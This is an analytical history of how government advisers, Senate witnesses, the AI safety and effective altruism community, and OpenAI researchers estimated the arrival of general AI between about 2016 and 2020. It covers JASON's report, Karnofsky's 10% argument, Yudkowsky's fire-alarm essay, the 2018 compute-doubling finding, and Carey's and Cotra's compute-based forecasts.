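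He told the senators that industry laboratories were "publishing everything they discover", a claim that has not held up. Sutskever had already written privately that OpenAI might not stay so open.

### The Pentagon's four questions

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, got the most direct questions. The Pentagon's research office believed that its robots coped badly in unfamiliar places and that it needed general machine intelligence to fix this. It asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives these answers:

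- **Had there been the breakthroughs that machines need to acquire knowledge as a general intelligence would?** "Generally speaking, no." Progress was rapid but came one domain at a time.
- **Could machines reason and plan in large, uncertain settings?** In some, such as city driving, but not because anyone had created elements of general intelligence.
- **Did neuroscientists understand social thinking well enough to help build machines that people would trust?** No, though machines that model their users' goals and plans had considerable potential.
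- **Could anyone verify that such systems would do what people wanted?** Methods for this were immature.

JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI, and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest. It gave no date for AGI. *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017), in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, summarised the study in stronger terms than JASON had used, and said sentient machines were "somewhere far over the horizon" and might always remain fiction.

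JASON's evidence came from briefings in June and July 2016, mostly by academics and government scientists. The speakers included Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell, who discussed the prospects for general intelligence. JASON still wrote that to most computer scientists the supposed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed", a line that MIRI quoted in its February newsletter. JASON cited no survey for this claim but quoted the Stanford panel in support. The White House had also used the Stanford report for its history of the field. The agreement between the three reports is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, especially since two of the best-known sceptics had sat on the Stanford panel.

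A bigger problem is that JASON treated AGI as a small research area, with few people and little money, inside the branch of AI that deals with representing knowledge. That area was making slow progress, but the most general systems of the next decade came from deep learning, which JASON expected to affect AGI "only modestly".

JASON observed that neural networks became more accurate as they and their training data grew, and that computing power was the main limit on both. It also considered a photograph of a street musician. No program in 2016 could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with enough data about human behaviour. Models that accept images can now do this. JASON did not ask what else more data and computing power might make possible if they were enough for a problem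 that seemed to need general intelligence.

### The Senate in 2025

In March 2025 another Senate subcommittee, on cybersecurity, heard from Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if "in the next few years" a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones. He did not say how likely this was, and he spoke for RAND's researchers, not the government. But he was asking senators to prepare for something like AGI well within the 20 years in which the White House had thought it very unlikely.

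The Washington Times (2025) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, discussing the use of AI in cyber operations, wanted the Pentagon to work with outside developers "moving at breakneck speed". He did not predict when AGI would arrive. In 2017 JASON had told the Pentagon that none of the main elements of its new military strategy depended on advances in AGI.

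## How the AI safety and effective altruism community estimated dates, 2014 to 2019

Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of world-changing AI within 20 years. Five months later, the White House called general AI "very unlikely" in the same period. The two forecasts barely conflict, since "very unlikely" can mean a probability of up to 10%, as it does in climate science. But the officials concluded that the long-term danger should have little effect on policy, while Karnofsky made it one of his organisation's main priorities.

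Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became the largest funder in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. The movement overlapped with a few small groups that worried about superintelligence. MIRI, in Berkeley, did mathematical research on how to control it. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, listed AI safety and AI strategy among its four research areas (FHI, 2017). AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, gathered evidence about when advanced AI would arrive, including the surveys of researchers.

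AI safety and effective altruism groups needed to estimate when human-level AI would arrive so they could decide where money and people should go. A donor who expects it in 15 years should fund researchers who can start immediately, but one who expects it in 80 years can build up university departments first, or fund work on malaria instead. A student choosing a career has a similar problem. There was little money to divide in 2015, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

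### Bostrom and Muehlhauser on how little anyone knew

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about what would happen after machines reached human level, and spends only a few pages on when they might do so. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes a passage in which Bostrom gives human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a "non-trivial chance" of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

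Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075. A reader in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes him as thinking that this left too little probability for later dates, even those after 2100. So the argument of the best-known book on the dangers of superintelligence did not depend on superintelligence being near. Many of its critics pointed to the limits of existing AI, and Brundage replied that they had missed this point.

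Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015 and then joined GiveWell as a researcher. In a 2013 essay summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than a hundred. He reviewed the question again for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) and found three main kinds of evidence, all weak.

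Muehlhauser thought only one survey was much use, Müller and Bostrom's poll of the hundred most cited AI researchers, because the others had mostly asked enthusiasts or people outside the field. But he thought even the best-qualified experts might be guessing. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems unreasonable when nobody can see how to build it, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. In the forecasts Grace had collected, the median date seemed to get about a year later every year, as it would if people were guessing this way.

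Extrapolating trends had worked better than expert judgement for other technologies. For AI, forecasters usually extrapolated the growth of computing power towards that of the human brain. Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight because estimates of the brain's computing power differed enormously and most researchers thought software was the bottleneck. The extrapolations roughly agreed with the experts' forecasts, but he warned that this might be because the experts had read them. This is certainly true of Shane Legg, who traced his date to a book by Ray Kurzweil.

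Muehlhauser checked the common claim that AI forecasters had always been too optimistic against the original predictions, and found that the worst hype about human-level AI dated from 1956 to 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell. About 70% of the individual forecasts in Grace's collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. The first generation's failures are a reason for some caution, but they don't show that researchers made the same mistake every decade.

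Muehlhauser's own 70% range was 10 to 120 years, though he said that on another day he might have given 15 to 90. He also confidently predicted that there would be no human-level AI within ten years, which turned out to be right. When he argued with other forecasters and changed their minds about part of their reasoning, such as what to learn from past failures, they rarely changed their dates. He thought their stated reasons might have had little to do with their dates, and that the same might be true of his own forecast.

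### Karnofsky's 10 per cent

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, forecast *transformative AI*, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this easier to judge, he listed three developments that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then causes such a transition
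- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016
- AI for surveillance, weapons or something similar that became the main cause of such a transition

This is mostly an easier target than human-level AI. A system that did brilliant biology and nothing else could be transformative.

Karnofsky agreed with Muehlhauser that surveys and hardware trends provided little information. He relied more on long discussions with three friends who were young AI researchers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt. They listed "core open problems", the important kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not, and discussed how researchers might solve each one.

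The list of problems did not seem especially long. Several seemed like they might share a solution, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where researchers could already name several slow steps ahead. He gave such meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

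This was a better method than asking busy people for a date, because the group had tried to identify what was missing. But the list was not public, so others could not easily check it. The three advisers were not a representative sample, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his post could not be highly convincing to outsiders. He named unsupervised learning as a problem that might prove very difficult and slow the whole field. Language models overcame much of that difficulty within a few years, so the group was not too optimistic on this point.

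"At least 10%" is also hard to score, since someone whose real estimate was 60% could say it. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a more thorough investigation would support 10%, and highly confident that it would support 1%. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036 and called it "very contentious".

### Why 10 per cent was enough to act on

Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He made it a priority anyway because he was comparing expected values. The value of a grant that matters only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years is roughly

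chance that it arrives in time × chance that the grant helps × what is at stake

With a 10% chance of arrival, the stakes have to be ten times as large for a grant to be as worthwhile as an equally promising one that is sure to be relevant. Karnofsky thought they were far larger, because an accident or deliberate misuse could be a global catastrophe. Few other donors were funding this work, and 20 years is not long for a philanthropist to build a research field from almost nothing.

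The short window also helped him answer an objection he had once found persuasive, that future AI would be too different from existing systems for early research to be useful. The objection is a good one if transformative AI is 80 years away, but AI that arrives in 15 years will probably have a lot in common with current systems. Early research is therefore most likely to be useful when it is most urgent.

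The same calculation, with a one-in-a-billion chance and a large enough disaster, could justify spending money on almost any fear, and Karnofsky rejected arguments of that kind. He said his 10% came from an investigation that could have produced a lower number, for example if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied. His case is weaker on the middle term, for which he gave no figure. He admitted that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile", the point on which Andrew Ng disagreed with him most.

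*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay from the effective altruism movement, put the chance of machines surpassing human intelligence this century above 15% "even under highly conservative assumptions". It argued that if researchers never found the right algorithms, they might still copy a human brain into a computer, so a confident sceptic had to rule out both routes.

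In 2017, Open Philanthropy acted on its estimate by granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. For comparison, MIRI planned to spend about $2.25 million that year.

### "There's no fire alarm"

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people who didn't want to act on a 10% chance, and waited for a clearer sign instead, would never see one that was clear enough.

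Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. He attributed the difference to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would similarly free people to act without embarrassment.

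He argued from history that if the people about to succeed couldn't tell, outsiders were unlikely to either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Like Russell's story about Rutherford, these examples were hand-picked, and they show only that a prediction of "fifty years" can be badly wrong.

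Yudkowsky also thought researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their work felt. He estimated that one machine learning student could do in a week what the entire field had barely managed five years earlier. But people at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard, so their work would feel just as difficult shortly before AGI as it had decades before. After any success, a sceptic could also say that the task had been easier than it looked, which had been a fair response to Deep Blue.

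One reader compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive like this, a good forecaster could say "twenty years" every year for decades. The drifting dates that Muehlhauser noticed could therefore come from good forecasts as well as from guesswork. The comparison fails if progress depends on something people can measure, such as computing power, because then they can see the wait getting shorter.

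At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Oren Etzioni later chose as a warning sign. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of future progress.

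Both answers were right, though the second only narrowly. GPT-2 fell short of 80% in early 2019, but other systems reached about 90% by the end of the year. So the panelists who replied knew something about the next two years, but their hesitation is still a reason to distrust their forecasts for the next fifty.

Yudkowsky also cited the gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations in the 2016 survey as a sign that people were making up their answers. A commenter pointed out that the respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for several jobs, each harder to automate than the last. They may have wanted their final answer to be later than all the others, which would explain some of the gap. Another reader, who worked on applications of AI, thought that seeing no sign of AGI in published research was at least weak evidence that nobody was about to build it.

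### Whether an alarm has sounded since

The response to AlphaGo fits the argument of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no event short of human-level AI itself would produce general agreement that it was near. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol as a possible sign that it was near, while most researchers seem not to have changed their views. GPT-3 did not produce agreement either.

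After ChatGPT's release, surveyed researchers gave earlier dates for human-level AI, and it became less embarrassing to predict AGI within a few years. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), an online discussion of the community's old forecasts, Yudkowsky wrote that ChatGPT "broke the logjam".

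His 2017 essay did allow for something like this, but only "very soon before the end". He was more or less right if AGI arrives around 2030, but if it takes until 2060, people will have had a clear warning decades in advance. Either way, experts have kept disagreeing, as he said they would, and the gap between Ege Erdil's and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts is an example.

Muehlhauser had already disagreed with Yudkowsky about how people would respond to progress in AI. In *Will AGI surprise the world?*, he predicted that policymakers and funders would start to respond once prestigious scientists said publicly that AI was plausibly two to six decades away, much as they had responded to global warming in the late 1980s. Yudkowsky expected the public to treat each breakthrough as just another press release. Muehlhauser's prediction is closer to what happened after 2022. He also expected that governments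 would know AGI was coming but still fail to coordinate well enough.

Yudkowsky's practical advice, quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), did not depend on any of this: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

### MIRI's shorter timelines and a bet on the end of the world

MIRI's staff had by then changed their own minds. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published in April, reported that senior staff now thought AGI was likely to come sooner than they had believed. It listed four reasons:

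- AI was attracting more money and talent.
- Leading laboratories had made AGI their stated goal.
- The groups associated with AGI looked more profitable.
- AlphaGo had beaten the best players without any major new idea, so other human abilities might need fewer breakthroughs than expected.

Only the last of these is about what AI could do, and the others are about effort. Karnofsky also thought that survey respondents might be overlooking effort when they extrapolated from decades of modest funding.

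MIRI's staff disagreed among themselves. Their average probability of AGI before 2035 had risen "moderately", but together they still put a "medium-to-high probability" on there being no AGI by then. MIRI gave no percentages, so nobody can score the forecast properly. The forecast led MIRI to put more weight on good relations with OpenAI and DeepMind, because new organisations would have little time to appear if AGI came soon. MIRI also decided to keep some of its new research private, partly in case the results helped someone build AGI sooner.

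In January of the same year, Yudkowsky bet Bryan Caplan, an economist who thought the danger was greatly exaggerated, that AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100 immediately. If the world has not ended by that date, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The pessimist received his money first, as in the bet a LessWrong reader had suggested for Elon Musk.

The bet is good evidence that Caplan was confident, but weak evidence of Yudkowsky's probability. People sometimes describe it as an even-odds bet and infer that Yudkowsky gave extinction by 2030 about a 50% chance, which ignores interest. A debt that doubles after inflation over 13 years grows by 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. Someone who expected to earn that much by investing the $100 could accept the bet without believing in the danger at all. Yudkowsky also said at the time that the bet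 was not very serious.

### Taylor's criticism

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, accused the field of favouring short timelines for reasons largely unrelated to evidence. She described an AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might bring AGI sooner. A colleague had called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

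Taylor argued that predicting AI will arrive soon helps attract money. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years. He later won a European project with a budget of over a billion euros, but many scientists soon considered the project a failure. In the 1980s some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat from a Japanese AI programme to get more government funding. Taylor also thought the field punished doubters. When Gary Marcus listed the limits of deep learning, prominent researchers complained that he had no alternative to offer more than they said he was wrong. Taylor did not think that most people were consciously lying, and she did not claim to know that AGI was more than 20 years away.

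One reader objected to her using words like "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits and that many of those she criticised were professors. Showing that people have a motive to say AGI is near does not establish that it is far, because an exaggerated claim can still be true.

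Nonprofits need donors, which weakens the point about them. MIRI (2017) raised $2.5 million in its year-end fundraiser the same year it announced shorter timelines. But Taylor had no evidence that the announcement brought in the money, and her theory doesn't explain Karnofsky, whose job was to give money away.

Her complaint about secrecy was stronger. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but did not want this known in case it drew others into building AI. Outsiders therefore could not check their reasons. However, people seeking money or status from short timelines would have publicized them.

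### How far the dates moved, and what members think now

Nobody polled this community regularly, so evidence of how its estimates changed between 2014 and 2019 is patchy. In 2014 Bostrom and many of MIRI's staff expected human-level AI after 2050, later than the most cited researchers did. By 2017 MIRI expected it somewhat sooner, mainly because of AlphaGo and the growth of the field. Open Philanthropy's estimate seems to have hardly changed. In the 2025 discussion, Karnofsky says that his November 2021 post also describes his view in the several years before it. In that post he still gave transformative AI a probability of "at least 10%" by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

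The big change came afterwards. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031.

Yudkowsky opened the discussion by accusing Open Philanthropy of having bad timelines and letting them control its funding. His main example was a 2020 report by one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI was 2050. He compared the organisation to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while someone else tries to get people into the lifeboats. Taylor had said that money made forecasts earlier, whereas Yudkowsky said that the largest funder had made them later. Both claims could be true of different donors, but neither Taylor nor Yudkowsky gave much direct evidence of how funding changed anyone's forecast.

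In his reply, Karnofsky concedes that his old dates may count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He defends the decisions, arguing that a 10 to 50% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent work, and says he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. Others who knew the organisation agreed that it had directed much of its AI safety funding at scenarios in which AI arrived early. Karnofsky also thinks that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy.

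This is a reasonable defence of a foundation that plans for several possible dates, but it is less convincing for people outside the foundation, who may have heard "2050" and chosen a career based on that date.

Another participant thought it was too early to say who had been right. He inferred from Yudkowsky's bet and a later tweet that Yudkowsky expected AI able to kill everyone and run the economy without people in about 2028 to 2030. He thought Yudkowsky would look better than Cotra if such AI arrived before 2037, which he gave a 55% chance, and worse if it came later. Yudkowsky replied that his position had been that nobody knew.

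Before ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked with AI Impacts, gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

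## The 2018 finding that training compute was doubling every few months

Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky had both found trends in the speed and price of computers a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI measured something more directly related to AI, the *training compute* of well-known systems, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. They found that it had been doubling every few months since 2012, far faster than computers were improving. OpenAI soon told Congress that this made near-term AGI hard to rule out. Others took the same trend as a sign that progress would soon slow.

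### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez plotted the training compute of 15 fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. They looked at compute per model because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

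Where they could, they counted operations directly. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps on each image. Each step is two operations, and training costs about three times as much as simply running the network, because the procedure also has to work out how to adjust every number in it. AlexNet's creators used 1.2 million images and went through them about 90 times:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

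That is about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The second method was to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time, then assume the chips did useful work a third of the time. This gives 0.0058 for AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five and a half days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend this steep.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, was at the other end, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 operations. The increase is roughly 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings. About 61 months separate the two systems, so compute doubled about every 3.4 months, and the line of best fit gave the same figure. OpenAI first published a figure of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling, which would have produced 12-fold growth. It later changed the comparison to the two-year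 doubling usually called Moore's law, which would have produced 7-fold growth.

Better chips explain only part of the increase. Compute grew mostly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers kept paying for them. Large training runs used one to eight graphics processors from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 over the next two years. OpenAI later added older systems to its analysis, going back to the perceptron of 1959, and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little change during AI's booms and winters.

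The doubling time depends more on the choice of systems than on the arithmetic. The graph is supposed to show the largest runs, but it includes DeepMind's first Atari program, which used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. One of the "models" is a search that trained 12,800 separate networks. The estimate for Google's translation system includes a 32-fold adjustment for the larger amount of data in the commercial version. The top two points are AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, game-playing systems that could generate as much practice as DeepMind was willing to fund. Without the game-playing systems, the search and the adjusted translation figure, the largest system is Xception, an image network from late 2016, at 5 petaflop/s-days. Between AlexNet and Xception, compute doubled about every five months. That is still remarkably fast, but over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months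 leads to more than 2,000 times as much compute as doubling every five.

Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency. But they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. They also thought the chance of rapid progress was enough reason to work on safety now.

### Brockman's argument to Congress

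Greg Brockman went further in his House testimony of 26 June 2018. The written version has a section on why AGI could come sooner than commonly expected. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems need algorithms, data and compute.
2. Data is becoming less of an obstacle, because newer systems can learn from unlabelled text or from simulations. OpenAI had just trained a language model on 7,000 books.
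3. Compute has grown 300,000-fold in six years, and existing kinds of hardware allow large increases for at least five more.
4. The algorithm behind nearly all recent successes, the neural network, is a simple idea from the 1980s that keeps matching more human abilities as it runs on faster computers.
5. So the next few years of compute, with modest improvements in algorithms, might be enough for AGI.

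Brockman did not claim that they would be. He wrote that it seemed unwise to be too confident in either direction. In the hearing he used a comparison with a phone battery. If it lasted a day in 2012, the same growth would make it last 800 years by 2018, and 100 million years five years later. (The sums are right, if the doubling continues.)

The transcript, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), also includes the opposing view. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, said that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, noticed the conflict and asked what the office was missing. Brockman answered that other people were arguing from intuition. He said that while hardware grew this fast, forecasters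 were "in a fog", and that near-term AGI was something "we can't rule out". Persons replied that large, complicated problems were easier to talk about than to handle, and that human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined it.

Persons's reply didn't deal with compute. Congressman Bill Foster, who had used neural networks as a particle physicist in the 1990s, gave Brockman the best support. He had recently worked through a tutorial for modern software and found the algorithms "not so different", but the difference in computing power "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap even if nobody had another brilliant idea.

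Ilya Sutskever made much the same case at a conference that autumn, and Brockman presented the doubling time at an O'Reilly technology conference as something to consider when planning for AGI.

"Can't rule it out" is a weak conclusion and easy to defend, because it holds even if AGI has only a 2% chance of arriving within ten years. Brockman gave no probability. His argument also depends on whether AI in 2018 was limited by compute or by ideas, and a graph of compute can't show which. But he did make one testable prediction, that the doubling would continue for five years.

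### How long anyone could pay for it

Two weeks after the hearing, the AI risk researcher Ryan Carey published *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), which estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. At a 3.5-month doubling, the compute used in the largest experiment grows tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of a given amount of compute falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

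For a ceiling, he took 1% of American GDP, or $200 billion, roughly what the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project as a share of its economy. That is 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and Carey calculated that the trend would reach it in five to six years. He made a small slip here, treating 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. The correct growth in cost is

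1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 tenfold increases a year with slowly falling prices, or

1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 with quickly falling ones,

so the trend would reach $200 billion in about 4.5 to 5.5 years. His conclusion survives, with a little less time to spare. A private company willing to spend $20 billion, about what Google or Amazon then spent on all research and development in a year, would drop out about a year earlier. Special-purpose chips a thousand times cheaper would buy another three or four years. Carey thought the whole thing had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, unless AI made the economy grow about tenfold a year.

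He called Brockman's five-year forecast bold. By his figures, no private organisation could keep up for that long.

### A simulated childhood

Carey's second question was what the trend might pass before it ended. Suppose an AI system learns as efficiently as a person, starts with similar built-in knowledge and gets similar data. If it also has enough compute to simulate a brain for 18 years, it should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. The median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected for simulating a brain was 10^18 operations a second. There are about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so a childhood takes

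10^18 × 18 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 operations

or some 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, about 3,500 times AlphaGo Zero. The trouble is the first number. Estimates for the brain ran from 3 × 10^13 operations a second, which the roboticist Hans Moravec got by comparing the retina with machine vision programs, to 10^25 for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry.

Carey also considered two harder targets. The first assumed an AI system that learned as slowly as AlphaGo Zero, which needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, that is 285 years of play, so the system would need a brain's worth of compute for 285 years instead of 18. The second and hardest target was to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons for a billion years.

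| Milestone | Operations | Year a 3.4-month doubling would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest brain estimate | 1.7 × 10^22 | Passed before 2018 |
| Childhood, median brain estimate | 5.7 × 10^26 | 2021 |
| 285 years, median brain estimate | 9 × 10^27 | 2022 |
| Childhood, highest brain estimate | 5.7 × 10^33 | 2027 |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | About 2035 to 2044 |

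The last two rows require more compute than Carey thought anyone could afford. He guessed that AGI would need much less compute than evolution, because human designers would supply most of the algorithm, and that it could come before or after the 285-year mark. It could come after because general intelligence might take more practice than Go. It could come before because AlphaGo Zero had started from scratch, and because simulating a brain may take far more operations than the brain's thinking requires.

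The first and fourth rows differ by a factor of more than 10^11, entirely because of disagreement about the brain. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. That figure would cut the median childhood to 5.7 × 10^23 operations, less than four times what AlphaGo Zero had used. Muehlhauser had given such forecasts little weight for this reason. Carey also suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet, a cruder test that I find more useful. Anyone who thought the remaining gap was larger should have expected AGI to take more than six years, which it did.

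### The pessimistic reading

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from the finding. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, he pointed out that it didn't change how much progress they had seen since 2012. If that progress had taken far more compute than they realised, each unit of compute had contributed less than they realised. The growth in compute was also less sustainable than they had assumed, because it was expensive.

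As a rough calculation, suppose compute explained all the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Someone who thought compute had grown 12-fold would attribute that progress to 3.6 doublings. There were actually about 18, so each doubling had produced only a fifth as much progress as that person thought. If compute growth then returned to its old pace, progress would slow to about a fifth of its recent rate.

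Garfinkel considered this the normal way to read such data. Drug companies spend more and more on each new medicine, and people in the industry treat that as bad news. Economists have the same worry about research on crops and computer chips. He saw no reason to treat AI differently without a clear argument.

One possible argument is that if AGI needs some fixed amount of compute, such as the amount a brain uses in a lifetime, then faster growth brings it closer, however poor the returns have been so far. Garfinkel accepted the logic, but doubted that anyone could show where that threshold was, that the trend would reach it before the money ran out, and that reaching it would be nearly enough for AGI. Even if all this were true, he thought the graph might only move the date from ten years away to five, and shouldn't much raise the chance that AGI was near in the first place.

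I think Garfinkel had the stronger argument, given what was known in 2018. Nobody had yet measured how reliably performance on a broad task such as language improved with compute. But his argument assumes that people could already judge AI's abilities accurately. Beating the world's best Go player and labelling photographs are hard to measure on one scale, so someone surprised by the graph could also have concluded that AI was more capable than it had seemed.

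### Sutton's lesson and Cotra's anchors

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, who had given human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had far outperformed methods that relied on human knowledge. In chess, researchers had tried to program in an understanding of the game, but massive search won. Search and self-play won in Go, and general methods also won in speech recognition and vision. Sutton wrote that researchers repeatedly build in what they know, which helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls and somebody overtakes them with search or learning on a larger scale.

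Sutton expected more compute because its price was falling over decades, so his lesson would hold even if companies stopped increasing their budgets and OpenAI's trend ended. The lesson does not include a date for human-level AI.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week in a post called "A Better Lesson". He wrote that people had designed the structure of the image networks Sutton cited as a triumph of learning, so that the networks could recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People had also chosen and labelled the training data. He thought researchers were still using their ingenuity, but on different tasks, and he objected to the cost and energy use of ever larger training runs. Brooks was right about where the ingenuity went, but a design that helps with every photograph is much closer to what Sutton recommended than a list of rules for recognising cats.

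Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020 for Open Philanthropy, usually known as "biological anchors", turned Carey's milestones into a full forecast of transformative AI. Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She answered with several anchors and gave each a weight:

- **A human lifetime (5%):** the compute a brain uses while growing up, adjusted for machines learning less efficiently.
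- **Neural networks (65%, across three versions):** a model about as large as the brain, trained on the amount of data that a network of that size would need. The versions differ in how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well.
- **The genome (10%):** a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- **Evolution (10%):** the compute used by all nervous systems since they first appeared, about 10^41 operations.

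Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. She then estimated how much compute the largest training run could use each year, given cheaper chips and rising budgets, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. This gave a median date of about 2050.

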